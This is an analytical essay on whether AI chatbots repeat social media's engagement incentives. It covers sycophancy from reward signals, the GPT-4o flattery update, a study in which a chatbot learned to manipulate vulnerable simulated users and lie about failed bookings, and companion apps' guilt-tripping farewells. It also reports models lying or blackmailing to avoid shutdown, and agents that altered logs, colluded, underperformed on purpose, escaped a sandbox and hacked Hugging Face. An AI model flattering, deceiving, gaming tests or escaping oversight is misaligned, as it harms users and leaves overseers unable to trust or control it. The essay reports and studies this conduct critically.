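In the A.I. Dilemma talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that AI companies would start a "race to intimacy", competing to provide the closest relationship in each user's life. One example was My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had launched ten days earlier using OpenAI's technology. Raskin had tested it by posing as a 13-year-old girl who had met a man 18 years older and was being taken out of state by him for her birthday. My AI replied with enthusiasm. When Raskin said the girl might have sex for the first time on the trip, it advised her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, but it also offered suggestions for the occasion. In the exchange that Harris and Raskin read out, it never questioned the man's intentions. On Twitter, Harris (2023) described another exchange, in which the chatbot explained how to cover up a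 bruise before a visit from child protection workers.

At that point only subscribers could use My AI. Fortune (2023) reported that they paid $3.99 a month and that Snap, Snapchat's owner, planned to extend the chatbot to all 750 million monthly users. Harris mentioned the restriction on Twitter but not in the talk, where he said that about 100 million Snapchat users were under 25.

*The Washington Post* also tested My AI, posing as a 15-year-old, and quickly got past its safeguards, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, had found My AI giving underage accounts advice on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer. In a later review, similar answers were still easy to get.

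In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot My AI to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) mentions alleged "risks and harms to young users" without describing them. The complaint is not public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025), and two commissioners opposed the referral. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, called the meeting that approved it "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He became the commission's chairman a few days later. Snap said the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot to Justice* (2025).

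Raskin's test exposed a serious safety failure, but it doesn't show that Snap had trained My AI to keep children talking. A chatbot that goes along with whatever people tell it could give the same answers without that training. Snap's placement of My AI at the top of the user's list of friends is better evidence for a race to intimacy. As Harris pointed out, the chatbot would still answer after those friends had gone to bed.

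In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Harris and Raskin give a broader account of what the companies are racing for. They say that having many users helps a company raise money for engineers and computers, and that the users' conversations become training data for the next model. They consider young users especially valuable because they may stay for life. This explains why a company would offer expensive chatbots to children who can't pay. It also makes the prediction harder to refute, because a company could be losing money on a companion chatbot and still fit the theory. A better test is what companies reward their chatbots for doing.

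### How flattery can earn a reward

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a program rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several ratings, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

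OpenAI does not publish its formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum, like the one that ranks a feed. In a hypothetical example, a user describes a quarrel with his sister that was mostly his fault. The chatbot could tell him so or take his side. One signal measures the quality of the advice, and the other is the chance that the user gives a thumbs-up.

| | Quality of advice | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward if a thumbs-up counts 0.5 | Reward if a thumbs-up counts 1 |
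|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 |

The candid answer scores higher until the weight reaches 0.75. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model towards sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Like a click in a feed, the thumbs-up is a proxy objective. People often press it because an answer helped them, but they may also press it because the answer was pleasant to read.

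A platform applies its feed's weights whenever it ranks posts, so changing a weight changes the next feed. A chatbot's developer applies weights during training, and the resulting habits then appear in every conversation, including ones about subjects that nobody rated. To undo those habits, the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people and, by the company's own account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had to go back to an older model that month.

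OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user-feedback reward contributed.

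Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

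This resembles what happened at Facebook after 2018, when managers trusted an engagement metric over their own researchers' doubts. Facebook kept much of its formula for years, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days of completing the release. It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

The quick correction is evidence that a company can act once a proxy has gone wrong. However, this version flattered people so heavily that many noticed and complained. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have had the same favourable test results and stayed in use.

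### A model that learns whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when developers reward a chatbot for little except user ratings. Carroll had also led the simulations of feeds that change people's tastes. The team took a small Meta chatbot that already had safety training, used other language models to play its users, and repeatedly retrained it on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

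Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. It also learned to tell customers their tickets were booked when the booking system had failed, because customers couldn't see the error and gave the chatbot good ratings.

In the most worrying version, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and to encourage only them. A simplified calculation shows why this earns better ratings. Suppose that, of 100 users, 98 like honest advice and two like encouragement, and each rating counts as plus or minus one.

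| What the chatbot does | Ratings from the 98 | Ratings from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | +98 | −2 | 96 |
| Encourages everyone | −98 | +2 | −96 |
| Encourages only the two | +98 | +2 | 100 |

The third policy has the highest total, so training moves towards it. A company that watched only average satisfaction would see a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity might not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues ran such tests on models trained with a user population that was 2% vulnerable, the scores were about the same as before training.

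Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but it led the booking assistant to discourage customers from taking the trip. In one case it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

This experiment also changes part of Russell's argument, which depended on a system that plans ahead. A chatbot can gain from manipulation much sooner because the rating may come straight after the answer. The harmful behaviour appeared when the researchers trained on conversations of just one or two steps. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to increase the harm much.

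The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation without any developer asking for it, provided that some users reward it and the model can identify those users. It can't show how often commercial chatbots manipulate people, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose how they would respond. The researchers also acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users enjoy the consequences of a harmful choice, is unrealistic.

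### How often chatbots flatter people and give way

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 commercial and openly available models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every selected post, other users had voted that the writer was at fault. On average, the models' responses contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. The Reddit users are a harsh standard of comparison because they have no friendship with the writer to protect, and the writer's own friends might also have been kinder.

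The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half used a sycophantic version, and the other half used one more willing to disagree. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

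These results match the incentive Harris and Raskin described. People prefer the chatbot that gives them worse advice, so a company that follows their preferences will tend to supply it. Users also may not notice the difference, since Fortune (2026) reported that participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally objective. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total, with similar results. But the experiments measured what participants said they would do when asked soon after reading or chatting, and did not track whether they later apologized.

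The newest measurement, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers facts and stereotypes. It used a language model to play a user who believes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user made a new argument at every turn and never accepted a correction. The test ended when the chatbot asserted the falsehood as fact, or after 25 turns. The table shows the share of 100 false beliefs and 100 stereotypes on which each model gave in.

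| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model was wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and its judgments matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled answers, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

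Ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct answer in between 50% and 89% of the cases they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to correct the user, but its reply left out the correction.

Few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. They are more relevant to somebody who returns every night to the same grievance or delusion. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions most often, in 44% of the turns that used them.

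### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Some chatbots are sold as companions. In the talk, Harris named Replika, whose customers talk to an artificial friend. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots. More than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study cited in the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*.

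In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, people felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before, and the loneliest benefited most. The relief did not last until the next day, but people felt it again each time they used the chatbot over a week. In one experiment, talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube.

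Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that relief which disappears by morning "suggests addictive technology". These results alone don't show that, because a phone call to a friend may also cheer somebody up for only an evening. To show addiction, researchers would have to find people using the chatbot more than they wanted to, or giving up other company for it. De Freitas cautions that he tested what the technology can do, and that a company may put it in an app with other incentives.

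He has also found evidence of those incentives. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper, he and two colleagues collected 1,200 farewells from users of six popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by hinting that it had something to reveal or by acting hurt. The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective produced up to 14 times as much further conversation as an ordinary goodbye, and people stayed more out of curiosity or annoyance than enjoyment.

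Clingy replies to a user's goodbye are the closest match to the feed that anyone has measured, because they prolong a session that the user has decided to end. One of the six apps, which its makers designed for well-being, used none of these tactics, so companies can make a companion without them. The study doesn't show whether companies asked for the tactics or their models learned them from romantic fiction or user ratings, but either way the companies have a reason to keep them.

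It is less certain whether long use harms people. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with nearly 1,000 participants found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with real people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The same problem makes it hard to interpret surveys of teenagers about Instagram.

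### The lawsuits

Several families say that chatbots contributed to their child's death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented or famous characters, after Google declined to release their chatbot. Google later licensed the company's technology and hired both founders back. Harris describes this history less precisely, saying that Google itself "spun out" a product too risky for it and that the company gained intimate conversations to train on.

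CHT gave Garcia's lawyers technical advice. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and refused at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. That November, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot's design caused her son's death.

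The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI designed it to make users psychologically dependent. CHT also provided expertise in this case. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying Adam had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that month.

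The Raine complaint matters more for the first-contact claim because it concerns GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI admitted had become too flattering, and alleges that the company rewarded attachment. Company documents could confirm or refute this, as Facebook's did for its feed, but until a court examines them, it remains one side's allegation. CHT has also helped bring some of the cases that its founders cite as evidence of harm, so it is not a neutral observer of them.

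### Altman, Hassabis and the Sora feed

By 2025 the heads of AI companies were making the comparison themselves. In June, about six weeks after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that describes social media feeds as "an example of misaligned AI". Altman wrote that the algorithms understand people's short-term preferences very well, but keep them scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences.

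Altman, who heads the company that Harris accused of starting the second race, makes most of the first-contact claim here, but his version is narrower. He describes a conflict between what a person wants now and what they want in the long run, which better training might resolve. Harris and Raskin also blame the business model, and they include damage to people who never use the product.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Athens that September that AI companies should learn from social media, where firms had moved fast before anybody understood the wider effects. He wanted AI to help users, not manipulate them for attention. His employer owns YouTube and still earns money from the problem he described.

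At the end of September, OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a scrolling feed of short AI-generated videos. Meta had just released a similar feed called Vibes. Harris called both "AI slop apps" and argued that they would take users from TikTok and show the companies which videos hold attention. The apps also combined the two contacts, since one system made the videos and another selected who saw them.

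OpenAI anticipated criticism of Sora's feed and announced that it was not optimizing the feed for time spent. Users could tell the ranking system in ordinary language what they wanted to see, the app would periodically ask about their well-being, and teenagers would have a daily limit on how much they saw. Altman wrote that most users should feel after six months that Sora had made their lives better. He said OpenAI would close the service if they did not feel this way and it could not fix the problem.

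That promise was unusually testable, but nobody got to test it before OpenAI announced in March 2026, just under six months after the launch, that it was shutting Sora down. Press reports attributed the decision to computing costs and a shift towards coding and business products. The closure shows that a company can abandon a feed before society depends on it, but OpenAI did not say it closed Sora because users felt worse.

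### Why chatbots might not follow the feed

That shift towards business products points to the main argument against the comparison. A feed earns advertising revenue from every extra minute, whereas many chatbot customers pay a fixed subscription, and each answer costs the company money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $15 if she sends 500 messages and nothing if she sends 2,000. If advertisers paid two cents a message instead, the company would keep $5 from 500 messages and $20 from 2,000.

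A company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to prolong a conversation, but it still wants subscribers to renew. Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a flattering chatbot. The most profitable subscribers write little and never cancel, and they could stay because they are attached to the chatbot or because they find it useful.

OpenAI learned how strong that attachment can be when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users objected, some describing the loss of a friend, that the company restored the old model to paying subscribers within days. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. Subscriptions gave the most attached users more influence over what OpenAI offered.

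Paid work is a stronger counterweight. A programmer soon finds out if a chatbot has praised code that doesn't run, and an employer that pays for thousands of accounts has no reason to want its staff attached to the software. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), economists at OpenAI and Harvard classified a large sample of messages and found that just 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, with another 0.4% for games and role-play. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, describe personal advice and support as one of the most common uses. The difference may be partly due to what each counts. Even a small share of use can affect many people, since users were sending 18 billion messages a week by then, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million.

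Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, has argued that chatbots may affect public knowledge in the opposite way from social media. On a feed, anyone with an engaging story can reach an audience, even people whom experts would dismiss. A chatbot is trained on a huge body of text, and its developer has commercial and legal reasons to prefer accurate answers, so it may give people with very different politics roughly the expert view.

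There is good experimental evidence that chatbots can move people towards expert opinion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. A chatbot optimised for good ratings has an incentive to be less persistent with a believer, and the models Tang and colleagues tested often gave way to users who kept insisting. Chatbots probably do move casual users towards expert opinion, but the effect may be weakest for committed believers, who most need it.

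Williams treats this outcome as an open question. He told Mounk, the host of a politics podcast, that anyone who wants to know how AI will affect public knowledge has to consider the companies' business models. He also stressed how uncertain nearly all of AI's effects are.

### Advertising and whether the incentives are fixed

Those business models are changing. Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not optimize for time spent. Its competitor Anthropic said it would keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude, because they would create an incentive to maximize the time people spend with it.

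OpenAI's promise rules out the crudest version of the feed's objective, but the company had also been comparing how people used different versions of ChatGPT. A company that picks whichever version people return to most can end up with a more compulsive product, even if it never trains a model to maximize time. This outcome is not certain, since sending fewer notifications did better in Facebook's year-long test.

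Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" and now co-directs the nonprofit New_ Public. In his Rome speech, *What Eli said at the Vatican about AI*, he agrees with CHT that economic incentives caused social media's worst problems, but says that AI's incentives "are not locked in yet". He compares sycophancy to the frosting on a cake because, he says, the expensive first stage of training does not make a model particularly sycophantic, and most of the trouble comes later, when companies tune it to be engaging.

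Tang and colleagues' results are only partly consistent with this. They tested three versions of Olmo, an open model, at different stages of training. The version that had completed only the first stage endorsed 8% of the stereotypes within 25 turns, compared with 44% and 62% for the two fully trained versions. But it also tended to repeat itself instead of engaging with the argument, so its low score may reflect weak conversational ability rather than resistance to persuasion. It was also wrong from the start in more than half of the cases involving false beliefs.

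Even if Pariser is right that the fault is technically easy to remove, a company may have commercial reasons to keep it, as Facebook did. Pariser's example of a better chatbot tells a depressed user to talk to someone, then helps them pick a friend from their contacts. If it works, the user closes the app and calls the friend. A company that sells advertisements then loses the revenue it would have earned from the rest of the conversation, while one that charges a subscription loses nothing.

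## 2025 to 2026: the claim in the campaign to slow AI

In 2023 Harris told his audience, "It's not the AGI apocalypse," and Raskin described the danger they were leaving out, in which an AI begins to improve itself and takes its instructions too literally. For example, someone wishes to be the richest person alive, so the AI kills everyone else. In The Singju Post's transcript, Raskin calls this "a significant and real concern" but says they have not come to talk about it. By November 2026 Harris was talking about little else. He now wanted a limit on AI systems that develop their own successors, and he had also changed how he used social media in his argument.

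### From a "very simple technology" to a "baby AI"

When Harris introduced the "first contact" claim in 2023, he called the feed "a very simple technology". He mainly argued that companies should slow the public release of language models before society depended on them as it did on social media.

His TED talk of April 2025 used the example of social media differently. In *The Narrow Path*, CHT's edited text of the talk, Harris (2025) calls social media "a totally preventable societal catastrophe". He distinguishes the "possible" of a technology, what it could do for people, from the "probable", what companies' incentives will make of it. Social media could have given everyone a voice, but its business model rewarded doomscrolling, addiction and political division, which he says was obvious to him by 2017. The talk's lesson is that people who look at incentives can see where a technology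 is heading and can still choose something else.

He then describes two probable outcomes for AI. If everyone gets the most powerful systems, he expects chaos from scams, hacking and biological weapons. If a few companies or states keep the systems to themselves, he expects dystopia, because he would trust nobody with that much power. His "narrow path" between the two matches power with responsibility, and includes product liability, whistleblower protections and limits on manipulative AI companions for children. He cites the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that a race can be stopped, but admits that AI is much harder.

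Harris also said he had changed his mind about AI systems that scheme, lie or try to escape. He had been "very skeptical" when friends worried about them, but he was persuaded by recent reports that models had lied to protect themselves when told they would be shut down, cheated when they expected to lose a game, and tried to rewrite their own code to get more running time. A year later he told The Great Simplification that models blackmail and deceive people "when you put them in certain situations". That qualification is important because researchers had often designed the situations to see whether a model would misbehave.

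The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025) transcribes Harris's interview of 27 November with the podcast host Steven Bartlett. Harris said that he and his colleagues used to call social media humanity's first contact with "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue", and that this "baby AI" had been enough to "wreck and break democracy". The 2023 passage that introduced the first-contact claim does not use the words "rogue" or "baby".

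"Rogue" is a poor description of a feed. An AI goes rogue when it acts against the wishes of the people who run it, but the companies wanted their feeds to maximize engagement. Earlier in the same interview, Harris called addiction, loneliness and polarization "success cases" of that goal. Facebook's employees could also change the weights in the formula without resistance from the feed.

"Baby AI" is a more useful comparison. Raskin said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that the feed could not make its own content and could only rearrange what people had made. If such a weak system did great damage, one that can write, program and act might do more. But this argument requires an estimate of how much damage the feed did, and it assumes that a stronger system will also have a bad goal. A better model could instead predict which posts a user will be glad to have read, if a company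 wanted that.

Harris found further uses for social media in 2026:

| Date | Occasion | What Harris said about social media | What he used it to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The A.I. Dilemma | A simple AI beat humanity | Slow the release of AI before society depends on it |
| April 2025 | TED talk | The catastrophe was preventable | Incentives reveal where a technology is heading |
| November 2025 | Bartlett interview | A narrow AI "went rogue" | Even a weak AI with a bad goal can do great harm |
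| April 2026 | Chris Williamson's podcast, Modern Wisdom | No company can drop autoplay alone | A careful AI company cannot hold back alone |
| April 2026 | Sam Harris's podcast, Making Sense | His predictions came true | People should take his method of prediction seriously |
| May 2026 | Visit to the Vatican | People remember a bad experience | The public already distrusts AI |

### A film, an encyclical and a run of interviews

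Harris told The Great Simplification that the 2023 briefings led CHT to make a "full pivot" into AI, which confused some people who knew its earlier work. Its founders did not drop social media entirely. Raskin testified in the New Mexico trial over Meta's treatment of children, according to Utopias' podcast episode *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*

The campaign's largest production was a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks what kind of world his child will inherit. The many interviewees include Harris, Raskin, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and the linguist Emily Bender. In the Making Sense interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), Harris says that Roher first hears from people who fear disaster and then, at his wife's urging, looks for hope among the optimists. The film's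 third part covers the race between companies, which Harris calls "the only story that matters". He blames that race for teenage suicides linked to chatbots, mass unemployment and the use of copyrighted work. An explanation this broad is hard to test, because almost anything a company does to make money would fit it.

The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026, and Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March. Critics mostly liked it. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive, and Metacritic gave it an average of 65 out of 100. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) puts its American takings at $1,271,825, about half of it from the opening weekend. At roughly $12 each, that is only a little over 100,000 tickets. Harris and Raskin had hoped for something with the reach of *The Day After*. Cinema takings are a poor guide to the film's eventual audience,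 though, because *The Social Dilemma* found most of its viewers on Netflix. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’*, gave 15 September as the new film's American release date on Netflix.

In May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI. Raskin told Masters of Scale that CHT had been "working behind the scenes" and talking with the Vatican, and that Harris was there the week the encyclical came out. This shows that the Vatican was willing to listen to CHT, but not that CHT influenced the text.

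El HuffPost's *Un 'arrepentido' de Silicon Valley, tras la encíclica de León XIV* reports that during the visit Harris described the Vatican's role as naming what people were trying to protect. He also said people already distrusted AI because of their bad experiences with social media, and he was encouraged by social media bans for children under 16 and by smartphone-free schools. This version of the claim is much more hopeful than "humanity lost", because people had learned something useful from the defeat.

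The claim is also about public opinion and needs evidence. Raskin cited a poll in which only 5% of Americans favoured developing AI as fast as possible without regulation. Even if the poll is accurate, people may want rules because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, regardless of what they think of social media.

That autumn Harris took the warning to audiences with different politics. He appeared on NBC in mid-September, on FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) a few days later, and on the left-leaning programme Democracy Now! on 8 October. The Fox interview followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Harris said on NBC that evidence of AI systems acting on their own should be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before the attacks of 11 September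 2001. He distinguished AI tools that people can control from autonomous systems, which he considered dangerous whichever country built them first.

### What the agents added

The evidence Harris had in mind came mostly from one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. It gave them a nearly impossible task and no internet access. According to the Indian Express, the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, altered logs, and recruited other agents to fail on purpose so they could learn how the test was scored. They then broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for clues. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did.

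People can now study the Hugging Face incident directly to learn whether an AI can pursue a goal in ways its makers forbade. The incident can worry even a reader who thinks social media feeds did no harm. Harris himself seems to need the comparison with social media less. Freedom Bunker's account of his interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, released in November 2026, contains no argument from social media. Harris relied on the Hugging Face incident and compared it with the nuclear close calls that led Reagan and Gorbachev to negotiate in Reykjavik.

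The feed and the agents both pursued a proxy objective, engagement for the feed and a test score for the agents. But Facebook earned money from engagement, whereas OpenAI gained nothing when its agents attacked another company, so OpenAI had a much stronger reason to fix the fault.

Harris was also demanding much more than the slower public releases he asked for in 2023. He now wanted governments to draw a red line before AI systems could automate their own development in a closed loop. He told Kantrowitz that people at the laboratories thought this could happen in three to twelve months, but he did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how common the belief is.

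A company could run such a loop without releasing anything, so the 2023 proposal would not prevent it. The earlier argument about entanglement doesn't help much either, because a self-improving system might do damage before anyone outside the company used it.

Anthropic had by then done something close to the request made in the 2023 talk. In April it withheld Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, from the public, and Raskin says it gave 40 companies access so that they could repair their software. Kantrowitz brought this up and said the later public version was so restricted that typing "mitochondria" would end the conversation. Harris replied that other developers had copied the leading models by training their own on those models' answers, and that anyone could strip the safety controls from the copies for "a hundred bucks". He had given senators a similar warning about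 Llama 2 in 2023. He wanted a law against openly releasing models with dangerous biological abilities.

### Whether the earlier warnings were right

Harris still cites his predictions about social media as a reason to believe him. "Literally everything that we said was going to happen happened," he told Sam Harris in April 2026, though he added that he had foreseen the general direction, not every detail. In the TED talk, he recalled that people had dismissed his early warnings as a moral panic before "the evidence of harm rolled in".

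Later experiments on feeds mostly do not support the strongest warnings. Affective polarization was already rising before feeds existed, so a forecast that it would rise further was fairly safe. Harris could claim that forecast as a success only if he showed that feeds caused the increase. The evidence for his warnings about compulsive use is better.

He dismissed the risk from advanced AI in 2015 and says he was "really wrong". His mistake, though, was about how quickly the technology would improve, not about what companies would do with it. That suggests a limit to his method, because knowing a company's incentives may show what it will try to build but not when it will succeed. A warning about the next three to twelve months depends heavily on that timing.

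Dan Williams, the philosopher who thinks chatbots may improve public knowledge, is more cautious about forecasting in general. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams expects AI to change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. He concludes that nobody can be very confident how it will unfold. This is a reason to doubt reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

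### Whether companies in a race can stop

The social media comparison is most useful now as evidence of how companies behave. In the Modern Wisdom interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Harris asks listeners to imagine an internet without autoplaying videos. He says no company will turn off autoplay on its own, because its users would leave for one that kept it, so ending it would take a rule. He applies the same reasoning to Anthropic, saying that if it released weaker models than its rivals, or released them later, it would lose users, investors and its place in policy discussions.

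The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, disagrees and says the laboratories are free to stop on their own. Several of them stopped some of their work in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests.

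These pauses refute the strongest form of Harris's claim, that a company in a race cannot stop alone. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. OpenAI began releasing another model, GPT-6 Astra, within a week of restarting the delayed training run. Anthropic released its new Claude Opus 5.5 the same week OpenAI announced its September pause. Most of the pauses also came after the companies' own systems had misbehaved, when continuing could have brought lawsuits and investigations. Freedom Bunker mentions sceptics who suspect that a slowdown could become a way to control access to the best models. If they are right, a company might profit from holding a model back, and its restraint would show little about the race.

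On 28 July nearly 1,300 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Harris told Kantrowitz that the signatories were saying "we want to slow down". His description goes further than the statement, which did not call for a pause at the time.

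In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris says that the race changes once companies are more afraid that everyone will lose than that they will lose to one another. Adding a risk of disaster to the earlier example of two racing companies shows when this is true. Each still earns 3 if both test and 2 if both release, and a company that releases alone earns 5 while its rival earns nothing. But now the risk from any release lowers each company's expected earnings by 4, no matter who released the model.

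| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −4, B gets 1 |
| A releases | A gets 1, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

A now does better by testing if B tests, because 3 is more than 1. But if B releases, A does better by releasing too, because the danger already exists and A can at least earn something. So fear makes an agreement possible but isn't enough to produce one, because each company also has to believe that the other will hold back. This is why Harris and Raskin talk so much about "common knowledge". It is also a good argument for the outside evaluators whom Harris called a step in the right direction on NBC, since they could check whether a rival was keeping its word.

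The size of the prize matters as well. If a company earns *T* by releasing alone and the risk costs it *L*, it will test alongside a rival that tests only if

$$L > T - 3.$$

Raskin says people inside the companies expect the first self-improving AI to bring military and technological dominance. Anyone who believes this will put *T* very high, and would hold back only if they feared an even greater loss.

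Social media companies had little of this fear. A feed that made teenagers unhappy did not threaten to destroy Meta, so for most of its history *L* was close to zero. An AI that escapes control could hurt the company that built it along with everyone else, so the laboratories, unlike Facebook, have a reason to stop. The feed is a better guide to harms that build up slowly and fall on other people, such as those from a chatbot that flatters its users. The company may lose customers if it corrects the flattery, and nobody can easily trace a ruined friendship back to the chatbot's training.
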